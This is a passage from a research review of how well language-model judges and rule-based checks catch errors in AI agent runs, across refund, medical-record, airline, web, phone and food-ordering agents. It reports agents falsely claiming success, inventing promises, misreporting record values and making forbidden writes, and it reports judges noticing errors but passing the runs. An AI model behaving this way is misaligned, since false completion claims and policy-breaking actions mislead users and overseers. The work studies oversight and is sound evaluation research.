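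The invented promises are a more worrying failure, because the judge had the evidence to catch them but caught only 9 of 50. Mohammadi had used four different sentences. The judge flagged one of them, a €10 voucher offered as an apology, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In a run with an invented subscription cancellation, the judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. With only four sentences tested, the 18% detection rate could easily have been much higher or lower, but a company clearly shouldn't assume that a judge told to check the steps will also check the reply against them.

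With the same prompt, a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones, so its 99% recall doesn't show that it can detect errors. It did name the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so the text of a run influenced which step the judge named but had little effect on whether it flagged the run.

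Mohammadi also wrote a check with eight rules. It caught every case of four of the six error types, with no false alarms. It missed every redundant lookup, because those broke none of the rules, and every invented promise, because no rule checked the reply.

### Medical-record agents

Ghafouri's experiment is closer to a high-stakes deployment. It uses MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks in which an agent looks up test results, records vital signs and places orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri added 15 tasks on potassium and magnesium replacement to get more medication orders. The judges assessed orders that the agent had submitted, which the system acknowledged but didn't carry out.

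Two open-weight agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based check. The grader compares answers with a reference and tests the orders, while the stricter check also covers required laboratory tests and whether reported values match the record. This left 137 agent runs, and Ghafouri scripted another 56, which included nearly all the runs with medication orders. Planting eight types of error in these 193 correct runs produced 416 faulty ones. Another 60 runs had harmless edits, such as a trailing zero on a reported number, to test whether the judges reacted to the editing itself, and they mostly did not.

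Six open-weight judges, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, read the runs in different views. The table averages their results, all obtained with the same instruction to check each step.

| What the judge sees | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also what the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
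| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the instruction asked for an overall verdict instead, the first two figures for unchanged answers were −0.01 and 0.49, so changing what the judges saw made far more difference than changing the wording. The argument about identical prompts explains the first zero but not the one beside it, where the errors did change the final answer and the judges still could not detect them. A wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one to a reader who can't see the laboratory result. To detect an error, a judge therefore has to see both the error and something that contradicts it.

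The third row shows that giving the judge the record system's responses as well raised discrimination sharply and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. The tool calls alone show that the agent ordered magnesium, but not whether the patient's magnesium was low, and a judge that sees only those calls seems to flag many correct orders for lack of evidence.

Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced discrimination by 0.18 on misreported values, where the agent gives a figure that contradicts the record. This may be because the reasoning sometimes repeats the false figure and makes it look supported, although Ghafouri didn't test this. Misreported values were the hardest error to detect even when the judge saw the full run, with a Δ of 0.45. In a review of 40 wrong "safe" verdicts, the judge acknowledged in nine explanations that the reported value contradicted the record, but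 passed the run anyway. Mohammadi's judge did the same with invented promises. Changing what the judge sees won't fix such cases, because it already found the discrepancy and didn't treat it as an error.

#### The most dangerous errors

Ghafouri's rules rated 12 of the planted errors as potentially causing permanent harm or death. Nine were tenfold overdoses, two were decisions that ignored a laboratory result, and one was a wrong clinical code. When shown the full run, five of the six judges caught all 12. The sixth, MedGemma 27B, missed four of the overdoses. Although MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 27B trained further on medical material, it also did worse than the general model overall (0.73 against 0.81).

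Twelve severe errors, most of them of one kind, are too few to show that judges catch dangerous errors in general. No clinician reviewed the severity ratings. Recall can also mislead here. Judges that saw only the task and final answer, and gave an overall verdict, flagged runs containing these errors 89% of the time. But none of the 12 errors changed the final answer, so these judges must have flagged the correct original runs at about the same rate.

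#### What the judges, the grader and the rules each caught

The next table compares the benchmark's grader, the rule-based check and a majority vote of the six judges with the full run.

| Planted error | Runs | Grader | Rule-based check | Majority of judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
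| Order contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because the final answer and the order were both right. A database comparison accepts a refund without an eligibility check for the same reason. The grader did well on everything else because it had the expected answers, which a hospital would not have for live orders.

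The judges flagged 95% of the skipped checks, but their discrimination on this error was at most 0.74, which means they also flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

Judges and rules together, without the expected answers, caught 97% of the errors. For every type except misreported values, one of the two caught all the cases. The remaining misses, about a dozen runs, were therefore all misreported values, and the combination missed roughly one in five of those. This result is also somewhat favourable to the rules, because Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors. Correct runs also had to pass the rules to enter the test, so the rules could not raise false alarms there. They probably would raise some on a ward, where correct work varies more.

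### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The labels in these experiments are about as reliable as labels can be, but natural errors are much harder to label. Mahmud tested chip designs that language models had got wrong, and first had to discard 6 of 120 pairs. In those six, the supposedly faulty design worked and had failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulator. They accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewing models appeared to miss.

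Planting errors gives exact labels, but the researcher chooses the errors. Mohammadi tested how much this matters by having Qwen 2.5 14B act as the refund agent in 60 runs. The rule-based check and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. The judge, told to check each step, flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the planted version, the agent says it is looking into the matter, which makes the omission fairly obvious. In the seven natural cases the judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that read as if the request had been resolved.

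With only 13 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%, but even 75% is below the 88% for planted stops. The same model was also both agent and judge.

The medical study has a similar mismatch between planted and natural errors. To plant a skipped check, Ghafouri removes a laboratory test and lets the order go ahead. The rules found nine problems among 587 unedited agent runs that the grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify that decision. Ghafouri did not evaluate the judges on those nine, and a judge that detects an order placed without a test might miss a skipped test when there is no order.

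Researchers in other fields have more directly compared planted errors with errors that models make themselves. Mahmud used 42 chip designs for which there was both a planted bug and one that a language model had made. In 504 checks of each kind, twelve models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed the planted bug 9 times and the model-made bug 28 times. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check academic citations, reports a larger gap for false references, though from a small set of model-written ones.

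| What the judge checked | Judge | Planted errors caught | Model-made errors caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chip designs | 12 models pooled | 98% | 94% |
| Citations | GPT-5.1 | 85% | 66% |
| Refund runs that stop early | Qwen 2.5 14B | 88% | 46% |

Planted errors may be easier to catch partly because edits leave traces. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant contradictions in research papers, then asked human raters to check a sample of 50. The raters found that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) raises a related concern about bugs planted in software. It accepts them as a valid substitute for real bugs in many settings, but warns that they may over-represent simple arithmetic and logic mistakes.

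The three comparisons in the table agree, so recall on simple planted errors is probably higher than recall on errors that agents make on their own. It isn't a strict upper limit on that recall, though, because researchers can also make planted errors unusually hard to detect. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had customer-service agents follow altered guidelines, and selected alterations whose violations one judge had failed to detect. A judge could well do better on ordinary violations than on these selected ones.

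The share of errors a judge catches depends as much on the mix of errors as on their difficulty. Mohammadi's step-checking judge caught 86% of the planted errors in a set split evenly among six types. If half of the errors were invented promises and the rest were split evenly among the other five types, the same judge would catch 59%. A company that knows roughly how often its agent makes each type of error can weight the recall for each type accordingly, but it has to get those frequencies from its own runs.

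A check tuned to planted errors may work less well on natural runs. After the eight rules missed every redundant lookup, Mohammadi tried a ninth that required the exact sequence of steps in the script. It caught all 50 planted cases and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 natural runs that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

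### How much 100 correct runs can show

A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 correct runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% (see the first section). At the refund desk, where 1% of runs are faulty, a judge with 86% recall and a 3.6% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 19%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Mohammadi would have needed about 3,700 correct runs with no false alarms.

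Runs from the same script all follow one tidy sequence, while real agents take detours, so adding more of them would not be enough. Of the 47 natural runs that had passed the rules, the step-checking judge flagged four (9%). In all four, the agent had repeated a tool call, which a strict reviewer might call an error but most companies would ignore.

Ghafouri's correct runs are more varied, and each judge falsely flagged between 1% and 14% of them. Ghafouri estimates that even the strongest judge's flags would be right only 25% of the time if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% of the time if 5% were.

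### Whether larger judges do better

Neither study tested a commercial model. The argument about errors the judge isn't shown applies to any judge, but the other figures apply only to the models tested. Size alone doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B flagged everything, since Qwen3 8B, a newer model that reasons before answering, reached a Δ of 0.67 on the medical runs.

Yang and colleagues tested small and large judges on the same 318 simulated conversations in airline, healthcare and insurance support, which had an average of 3.7 planted violations each. Qwen3 8B caught 26% to 32% of the violations, depending on the industry, GPT-5 caught 78% to 84%, and Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%. Gemini wrongly flagged at most 8% to 12% of the compliant turns. One judge had already missed these violations, so the results are strong evidence that better models miss fewer errors of this kind. They also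 suggest that current models would do better than Qwen 2.5 14B on the refund desk's invented promises, though the conversations in this test had no tool calls.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found much less favourable results in *Time to REFLECT*. They planted errors in the runs and reports of research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. They then had 14 models score the faulty and original versions separately. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the faulty version a lower score in 19% of pairs with a reasoning error, 53% with a tool-use error and 35% with an error in the final report. No model exceeded 55% for any of the three error types.

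These percentages come from quality scores, so they don't measure recall. A tie counted as a miss, so a judge that noticed a flaw but thought it too small to change the score got no credit. When GPT-5.4 scored individual steps instead of whole runs, its success on reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56%. The low percentages are therefore partly a result of asking for one grade for a long run, in which a single bad step hardly changes the total. A company that wants to find a skipped eligibility check should ask its judge whether any step broke the rules rather than how good the run was.

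## Agent runs whose true outcome is known from records or expert labels

Planted errors have exact labels, but judges seem to catch them more easily than the errors agents make on their own. To score a judge on agents' own errors, researchers need another way to establish what happened in each run. Some benchmarks check the database after the agent finishes, and others have experts read the runs.

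Tau2-bench, like its predecessor τ-bench, fails a run if the final database differs from the expected one. Each task has a written policy, a language model that plays the customer, and a list of correct actions that determines the expected database. AppWorld similarly tests whether an agent made the right changes to the records of simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Neither check depends on how the agent describes its work.

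### False success on tau2-bench

Advani took 9,876 airline, retail and telecom support runs by eight model families from tau2-bench's public leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed the database check. Advani searched the agent's closing message in each failed run for fixed phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Advani labelled the 616 runs with only claims as false successes and the 753 with only admissions as honest failures, and set aside the other 361 as ambiguous.

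Agents differ widely in how often they hide a failure in this way. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. They made up 45% of failures in airline support and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the customer can check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check discourages false claims, but one domain with about 15 cases is too little evidence to establish that.

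Five judges then read about 95 of the false successes and 105 successful runs and stated whether the agent had completed the task in each. Advani tried five prompts, including a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the task's expected actions, which the agent had not seen. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

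| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full run | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Run without the closing message | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Run without any of the agent's messages | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Full run and the expected actions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

With about 200 runs, each of these figures could be off by about 0.08, so the differences between rows mean little. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better than Sonnet.

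### Whether confident language explains the misses

Advani attributes this to judges taking a confident closing message as evidence that the agent did the work. There is good evidence that the message affects them. Among runs that had all failed, the judges gave a false success a higher suspicion score than an honest failure only 18% to 30% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so about 50% of the time.

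But confident language can't explain most of the misses, because removing the closing message barely helped, and neither did removing everything the agent wrote.

Part of the trouble may be that the false-success label can cover runs in which the agent says nothing false. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a tau2-bench run in which the agent cancels a flight reservation at the customer's request, even though the policy doesn't allow it. If the agent then tells the customer that the reservation has been cancelled, the statement is true, but Advani's method would label the run a false success because the database check fails and the message contains a completion phrase. A judge could check the whole reply against the tool results and find no contradiction. It would need the policy to see the error, and Advani's five prompts did not include the policy. Human reviewers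 confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels, but Advani had asked them to classify how the run closed, so their answers don't show how many of the claims were literally false.

Missing information doesn't fully explain the judges' poor performance either. Three judges had the list of expected actions and could have checked it against the tool calls, but they still did little better than chance. This is the most worrying result in the study, and its cause is unclear.

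### Text classifiers as detectors

Advani also trained simple classifiers that predict false success from counts of the words and two-word phrases in a run. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. They took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

These results need more caution than the judges' because Advani used the wording of the closing message both to define false success and to detect it. Every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, whereas a successful run can end in any way, including with a correct refusal. A classifier can therefore beat chance by recognising completion phrases, without detecting whether the claims are true. The classifier's most important features were indeed "has been", "successfully" and "refund of".

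Advani ran three checks for this circularity. Removing the 30 most important features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, but the classifier used over 1,800 features, and many of the others probably carry the same information. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. This is better evidence because the labels come only from the closing message. However, both checks seem to have split the runs at random, which would put the same tasks in training and testing, so a classifier could learn which tasks agents usually fail. A stricter test would use new tasks and compare false successes only with successful runs that also contain a completion phrase.

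The third check used AppWorld, where agents finish by writing a status of success or failure to a database, so the label doesn't depend on wording. Among failed runs, Advani compared 1,425 in which the agent reported success with 454 in which it reported failure. A classifier given only the sequence of app calls scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

That comparison is unfair to the judges. All of these runs had failed, and Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always "no". A judge that gave this answer every time with the same confidence would be perfectly accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5. The AppWorld result shows that an agent's actions predict whether it will admit a failure, but it doesn't show that judges can't detect one.

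Advani's estimate of the practical benefit also needs adjusting. In that estimate, flagging the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs would catch 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But according to the reported precision figures, about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of the false successes in the judge's test by flagging 10% of runs. If that test had the same share of false successes as the classifier's, the judge's 13% would become roughly 16%. The classifier's figures imply an AUROC of around 0.9, so they probably come from the random split and would be lower on new tasks.

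A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. A simple version scored between 0.79 and 0.83 when given 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. A company could build a useful detector this way, but it would first need to find 50 or more of its own agent's false successes by other means.

### Forbidden writes

Im studied the same airline and retail tasks with different agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, in 2,160 runs. GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge and assessed each run twice. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases but matched the database check on only 56.2% of runs.

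In nearly all of the disagreements, the judge missed a run that the database check had failed. The check failed 1,007 runs, and the judge flagged 78 of them, a recall of about 8%. It also flagged 17 of the 1,153 runs that the check passed. Treating the judge's verdicts as yes or no gives an AUROC of 0.53, in line with Advani's results. The repeat rate was high mostly because the judge rarely flagged anything.

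To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague read 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic verdicts. They recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone. They confirmed 11 forbidden writes, including the cancelled reservation. Im then gave the 120 runs to two stronger judges, with and without the policy. The recall and false-alarm rates below come from Im's estimates for all 2,160 runs. For these rates, a run is faulty if the agent mishandled the request.

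| Method | Forbidden writes caught, of 11 | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 11% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0 | 11% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 23% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 1 | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 70% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 100% | 74% |
| Rule-based check | 11 | 50% | 3% |
| Database check | 11 | 84% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, did far better than the GPT-4.1 judges, but it approved 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With so few cases, its true recall on forbidden writes could be from about 17% to 77%. Its false alarms would also be a serious problem where errors are rare. At the refund desk, where 1% of runs are faulty, only about 3% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

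With the policy in its prompt, Sol caught every forbidden write, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that the reviewers had judged correct in all three respects. Im concludes that the policy made Sol stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones. That may be too harsh, because the reviewers had agreed to treat a run as compliant if its final state was, even if the agent had made and corrected missteps along the way. Some of the 40 runs could contain real violations, like the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found on τ-bench. A company that only cares about the outcome would still regard Sol's objections to those runs as false alarms.

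Even the reviewers found the policy hard to apply. After they met to agree on a criterion and tried again, their kappa on policy compliance was only 0.31. No automatic method matched their final policy labels more often than labeling every run compliant did.

#### What the rule-based check was told

The rule-based check that caught all 11 forbidden writes uses no language model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether a change occurred. It was bound to catch all 11, because Im counted a forbidden write only where the reviewers objected and this same test showed the change was unexpected. A fairer measure is the 53 runs in which the reviewers thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The check caught 24 of these, compared with Sol's 34, but it wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 fully correct runs. In most of the runs it missed, a change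 was due and the agent made the wrong change.

The check also relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change is due. Im suggests that a live service could specify this for each type of request. That would work for questions about opening hours, which should never change an order, but not for refund requests in general, because only some customers are owed a refund and the agent's job is to decide which. The service would need to get that decision from a separate source, such as an eligibility check.

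#### A judge placed before the write

When the agent could write directly to the database, the rule-based check found forbidden writes in 58 of 300 airline runs and 2 of 240 retail runs. Im tried to prevent them by having GPT-4.1 mini review each proposed change first. In the strictest version, the system blocked a change if the reviewing model still rejected it after two corrections. This did not significantly reduce forbidden writes, and in retail it tended to block legitimate changes.

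Judging from the logs, the reviewing model seems to have wrongly rejected some changes because it saw only a digest of the conversation, which cut each message to its first 800 characters. In one run, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the reviewing model repeatedly rejected a valid change on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status. In another, the digest left out the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Im did not measure how many of the wrong rejections came from missing text, but a developer could easily make the same mistake when shortening runs for a judge.

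### Web and phone agents

Judges do better when the result of the task is visible on a screen. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that time. The judges assessed 1,302 runs by agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as placing an offer on a second-hand phone, and their verdicts were compared with labels from six experts. About 30% of the runs that the best judge called successful had failed.

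The judges also checked for unnecessary actions with possible side effects, such as buying extra products, which are the closest equivalent in the web tasks to a forbidden write. One GPT-4o mini judge flagged 71% of the runs in which experts found such an action, but only 7% of the runs it flagged contained one.

The websites' own rule-based checks were also unreliable. They passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful, often because the agent completed the task in a way the rule's author didn't foresee. The same problem affects tau2-bench to a lesser extent. Im estimates that its database check failed about a fifth of the runs in which the agent handled the request correctly. Judges in these studies may therefore be marked wrong for passing some runs that were successful, but Im's small judge also missed about nine in ten mishandled requests when scored against the human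 labels.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 phone-agent runs in 59 apps. At least two people labelled each run. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models and found accuracies of 76% to 91%. Just over half of the runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have been much less accurate.

But accuracy doesn't show an important difference between the judges. For the 205 runs from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks in the set, the next table converts the reported precision and recall into the rates that matter for catching errors.

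| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 89% | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 91% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 97% | 24% |
| Rule-based check | 95% | 99% | 13% |

GPT-5.2 and the much older Qwen model have the same accuracy, but Qwen missed 18 of the 127 failed runs and GPT-5.2 missed 4. A company whose agent's failures are costly might well prefer GPT-5.2, provided it could review the quarter of successful runs that GPT-5.2 wrongly flags.

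Even Qwen's recall here is far above that of any GPT-4.1 judge on tau2-bench. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. On phone tasks, screenshots usually show whether, for example, an alarm is set, and the judge has no policy to apply. Wang and colleagues found that when at least four of the five established methods wrongly passed a run with Qwen as the judge, the agent had most often ignored a constraint in the request, such as having to choose the nearest car park, or had done only part of the task.

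### Invented facts and wrong answers

Two benchmarks test judges on agents' hallucinations, meaning output unsupported by what the agent was given or found. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 runs that ended in a plausible answer, of which 443 were wrong. The tasks range from general knowledge to sequences of tool calls. Thirteen models judged whether each run contained a hallucination and named the step that caused it.

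GPT-5 did best overall, with an accuracy of 71%, only slightly better than the 64% a judge would get by flagging every run. The reported averages imply that GPT-5 flagged about 64% of the wrong runs and 17% of the correct ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 81% of the wrong runs and 52% of the correct ones. These runs are harder to judge than those a company would normally see, because the researchers removed every run on which four models, including these two, fully agreed.

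Finding the responsible step was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right one in 41% of the wrong runs, the highest share of any model. For errors in tool use, the five commercial models averaged 12%, compared with 7% for random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 5%. Human annotators' first choices of step matched 85% of the time on the tool-use tasks, so the answer was not simply a matter of opinion. The models did worse on long runs, with GPT-5's success rate falling from 40% on runs of up to five steps to 24% on runs of eleven or more.

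In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave their judge a much easier job. They stopped each run just before a point where agents tend to go wrong, asked a model for the next action, and told the judge what kind of mistake to look for. In one case, an agent has to message a colleague, Mark, about his password. Its click on Mark's name fails, so the chat with another colleague, Mike, stays open. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's details to Mike.

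In a sample of 160 actions that people had also graded, OpenAI's o4-mini identified 79% of the hallucinated actions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 90%. These models, from 2024 and 2025, were told where to look and what kind of error to look for, guidance that a judge reading a whole customer-service run doesn't have.

### Whether stronger judges close the gap

Im's results are the best evidence that stronger judges help. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 changed little, but GPT-5.6 Sol raised recall from 11% to 70%. False alarms rose much less, from 2% to 23%, so Sol was better at telling good runs from bad, not just more likely to flag any run. But its agreement with the reviewers was not significantly higher than the rule-based check's.

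Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *AgentJudgeBench*. They had six judges, up to GPT-5.4, grade plans for business tasks on the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls, and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program graded the same plans against a reference plan. On the hardest requests, when the judges did not see the reference, agreement with the program's scores was between 77% and 82% for all six. Verma and colleagues call this a ceiling that a more capable model can't exceed.

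The band is weak evidence about error detection, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. A judge that gave every plan full marks would score exactly the agents' average grade, which could be high. The program also checks only the names of the arguments, so a refund call with the wrong amount would count as correct. Finally, the researchers made requests harder by making them vaguer, but kept the same reference plan. A vague request may have several good answers, so a strong judge could lose marks for accepting one that differs from the reference plan.

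One of their findings does fit with Advani's. Showing the judges the reference plan, which gives the right answer, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

There appear to be no published results on these tasks for judges from late 2026. The newest judge with human-checked results on tau2-bench is GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newest that Advani tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers already use later models as agents, but often grade them with weaker ones. In *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the 42 agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while the main judge was Qwen3.5-VL-Plus. An audit of scores that met set warning conditions found 143 cases in which this judge had given credit that the run's records did not support. In 86 cases the agent had been stuck in a loop, and in 20 the judge had apparently accepted text that only looked like a tool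 call. The audit didn't cover the other scores, so it doesn't show how often the judge gave undeserved credit there.

Sol did much better than GPT-4.1, so recall figures from older judges probably understate what the newest ones can do. The false-alarm rate is harder to predict. Sol and GPT-5.2 both flagged nearly a quarter of the good runs in their tests, so a company that upgrades its judge could catch many more errors but also send far more correct work to its reviewers.

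## Evidence from deployed agents and from banks

In a deployed system, an error can get through even if the judge notices it, because a person or another piece of software still has to act on the verdict, a step that benchmarks don't include. Sawyer Zhang, Alexander Wang and Sophie Lei of the software company Lumivate describe such a case in *Catching One in Five* (June 2026).

### A food-ordering agent and its release gate

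Lumivate's agent is a real product that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. It searches the menu, adds items to a cart, answers questions about products, applies dietary restrictions, and places the order once the customer confirms it. The researchers tested the version for a Singapore coffee brand, whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mixture of the two. In the test, a program simulated the customers. It picked one of 34 kinds of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, and ran a conversation with five to nine customer messages.

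Two automatic checks covered each conversation. One was a language-model judge, but the researchers don't name the model. It passed or failed each conversation on three criteria: intent (roughly, whether the agent did what the customer wanted), brand voice, and personalisation. It could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. Any failing score went into a ledger of problems, and the system turned recurring problems into tests for later versions.

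The other check, the release gate, was the only one that could block a release. It failed a conversation if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed condition written in code. It did not use the judge's scores or notes.

Reviewers then read the conversations in full, including the tool calls. They recorded a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages. In one batch they found 9 patterns, and the automatic system had caught 2 of them (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate had not failed any of those conversations. The "one in five" in the title is close to a pooled estimate of 18%, which the researchers treat only as a rough guide.

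The researchers present these figures as the judge's recall, but the figures don't measure it. A gate that ignores the judge would have missed the 23 defects however the judge scored them. The researchers describe the 23 as defects in the ledger, and the judge's failing scores feed into that ledger, so the judge may have detected some or all of them.

The 2 of 9 is harder to interpret. Going by the conversation numbers, the first batch is the first 31 conversations of the batch of 100. If the gate failed none of the 100, it can't have caught anything in those 31. The two catches probably came from the ledger.

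### Noticing, recording and acting

The most informative part of the study covers 220 conversations for which the researchers kept the judge's notes. The gate failed none of them, but the judge wrote a bug note on 125, or 57%. The researchers used a keyword search to sort the notes by subject.

| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under brand voice | Failed by the gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Order confirmation and other safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
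| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Product knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 121 | 0 |

The judge filed 121 of the 125 notes under brand voice because it had no better category for them, though only one of the 125 was about tone. The 121 included 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart. Of the 30 patterns that reviewers found across all batches, 15 had no matching criterion. Eight of these involved losing track of the cart, the quantities or what the customer was referring to. Three involved broken safeguards, such as placing an order without a clear confirmation. Two involved a failure to recover, for example when a customer asked for a human, changed their mind and could not get back to the agent. The last two involved allergens and out-of-stock items.

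An automatic check can therefore fail in three ways. The judge may miss the error. It may detect the error but not record it as one, or record it under a label that hides what it is. Or it may record the error properly, but nobody acts on it. The share of errors a company stops is the product of the share the judge detects, the share of detected errors it records properly, and the share of properly recorded errors that people act on.

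Suppose the judge at the refund desk notices something wrong in 75 of the 100 faulty runs but flags only 60. Its recall on a test would be 60%. If the flags are split into several categories and reviewers open only "policy violation", which holds 40 of the 60, the company stops 40 errors. At Lumivate, nobody reviewed anything the judge flagged, so its flags stopped no errors, and a better judge's flags would not have stopped any either.

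Failures to notice, record and act on an error each need a different remedy. Noticing an error depends on the model and the information it is given. Recording it depends on the form the judge fills in and on what the prompt tells it to count as an error. The judge in Mohammadi's study that mentioned an invented promise and then passed the run failed at the recording stage. Acting on the verdict depends on ordinary software, which a company can test easily by sending the gate a failing verdict and checking that the order stops.

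Lumivate's gate had the same problem before those 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381, it failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had not replied. In another 144, the agent replied and the judge wrote a note about quality, and the gate passed them all.

### The allergy example

In one test scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, which contains dairy, and then writes, "actually I just realised I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway." A careful agent would check the cart against the allergy before placing the order. It might list the drinks that contain milk and ask whether to change them. "Anyway" could mean that the customer accepts the risk or that they have forgotten what they ordered.

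To detect an error here, the judge has to connect the cart's contents, the allergy and the tool call that places the order, because none of these is wrong on its own. A judge that checked only the last reply would find a polite confirmation of the order the customer asked for.

Lumivate's judge had no criterion for safety, and the system logged this kind of case under brand voice. A developer who sorted the ledger by category would find an allergy problem among the complaints about tone, in a category with 43 of the ledger's 74 entries. The gate would pass the conversation because the agent had replied and had not broken any fixed condition.

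The researchers propose adding criteria for safety, safeguards, recovery and keeping track of the cart, and letting a failure on any of them block the release. They have not tested this, but they expect the new criteria to improve the labels while recovering few of the errors that depend on several messages, which they say the judge mostly misses. This prediction is odd because 114 of the 125 notes in their own table are about such errors.

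### Whether the judge's notes were right

The researchers argue that the judge usually detected the defects and that the system discarded its observations. The logs are direct, strong evidence that the system discarded them. The claim that the judge usually detected the defects is not well supported, because the researchers did not check whether the conversations with notes were the faulty ones.

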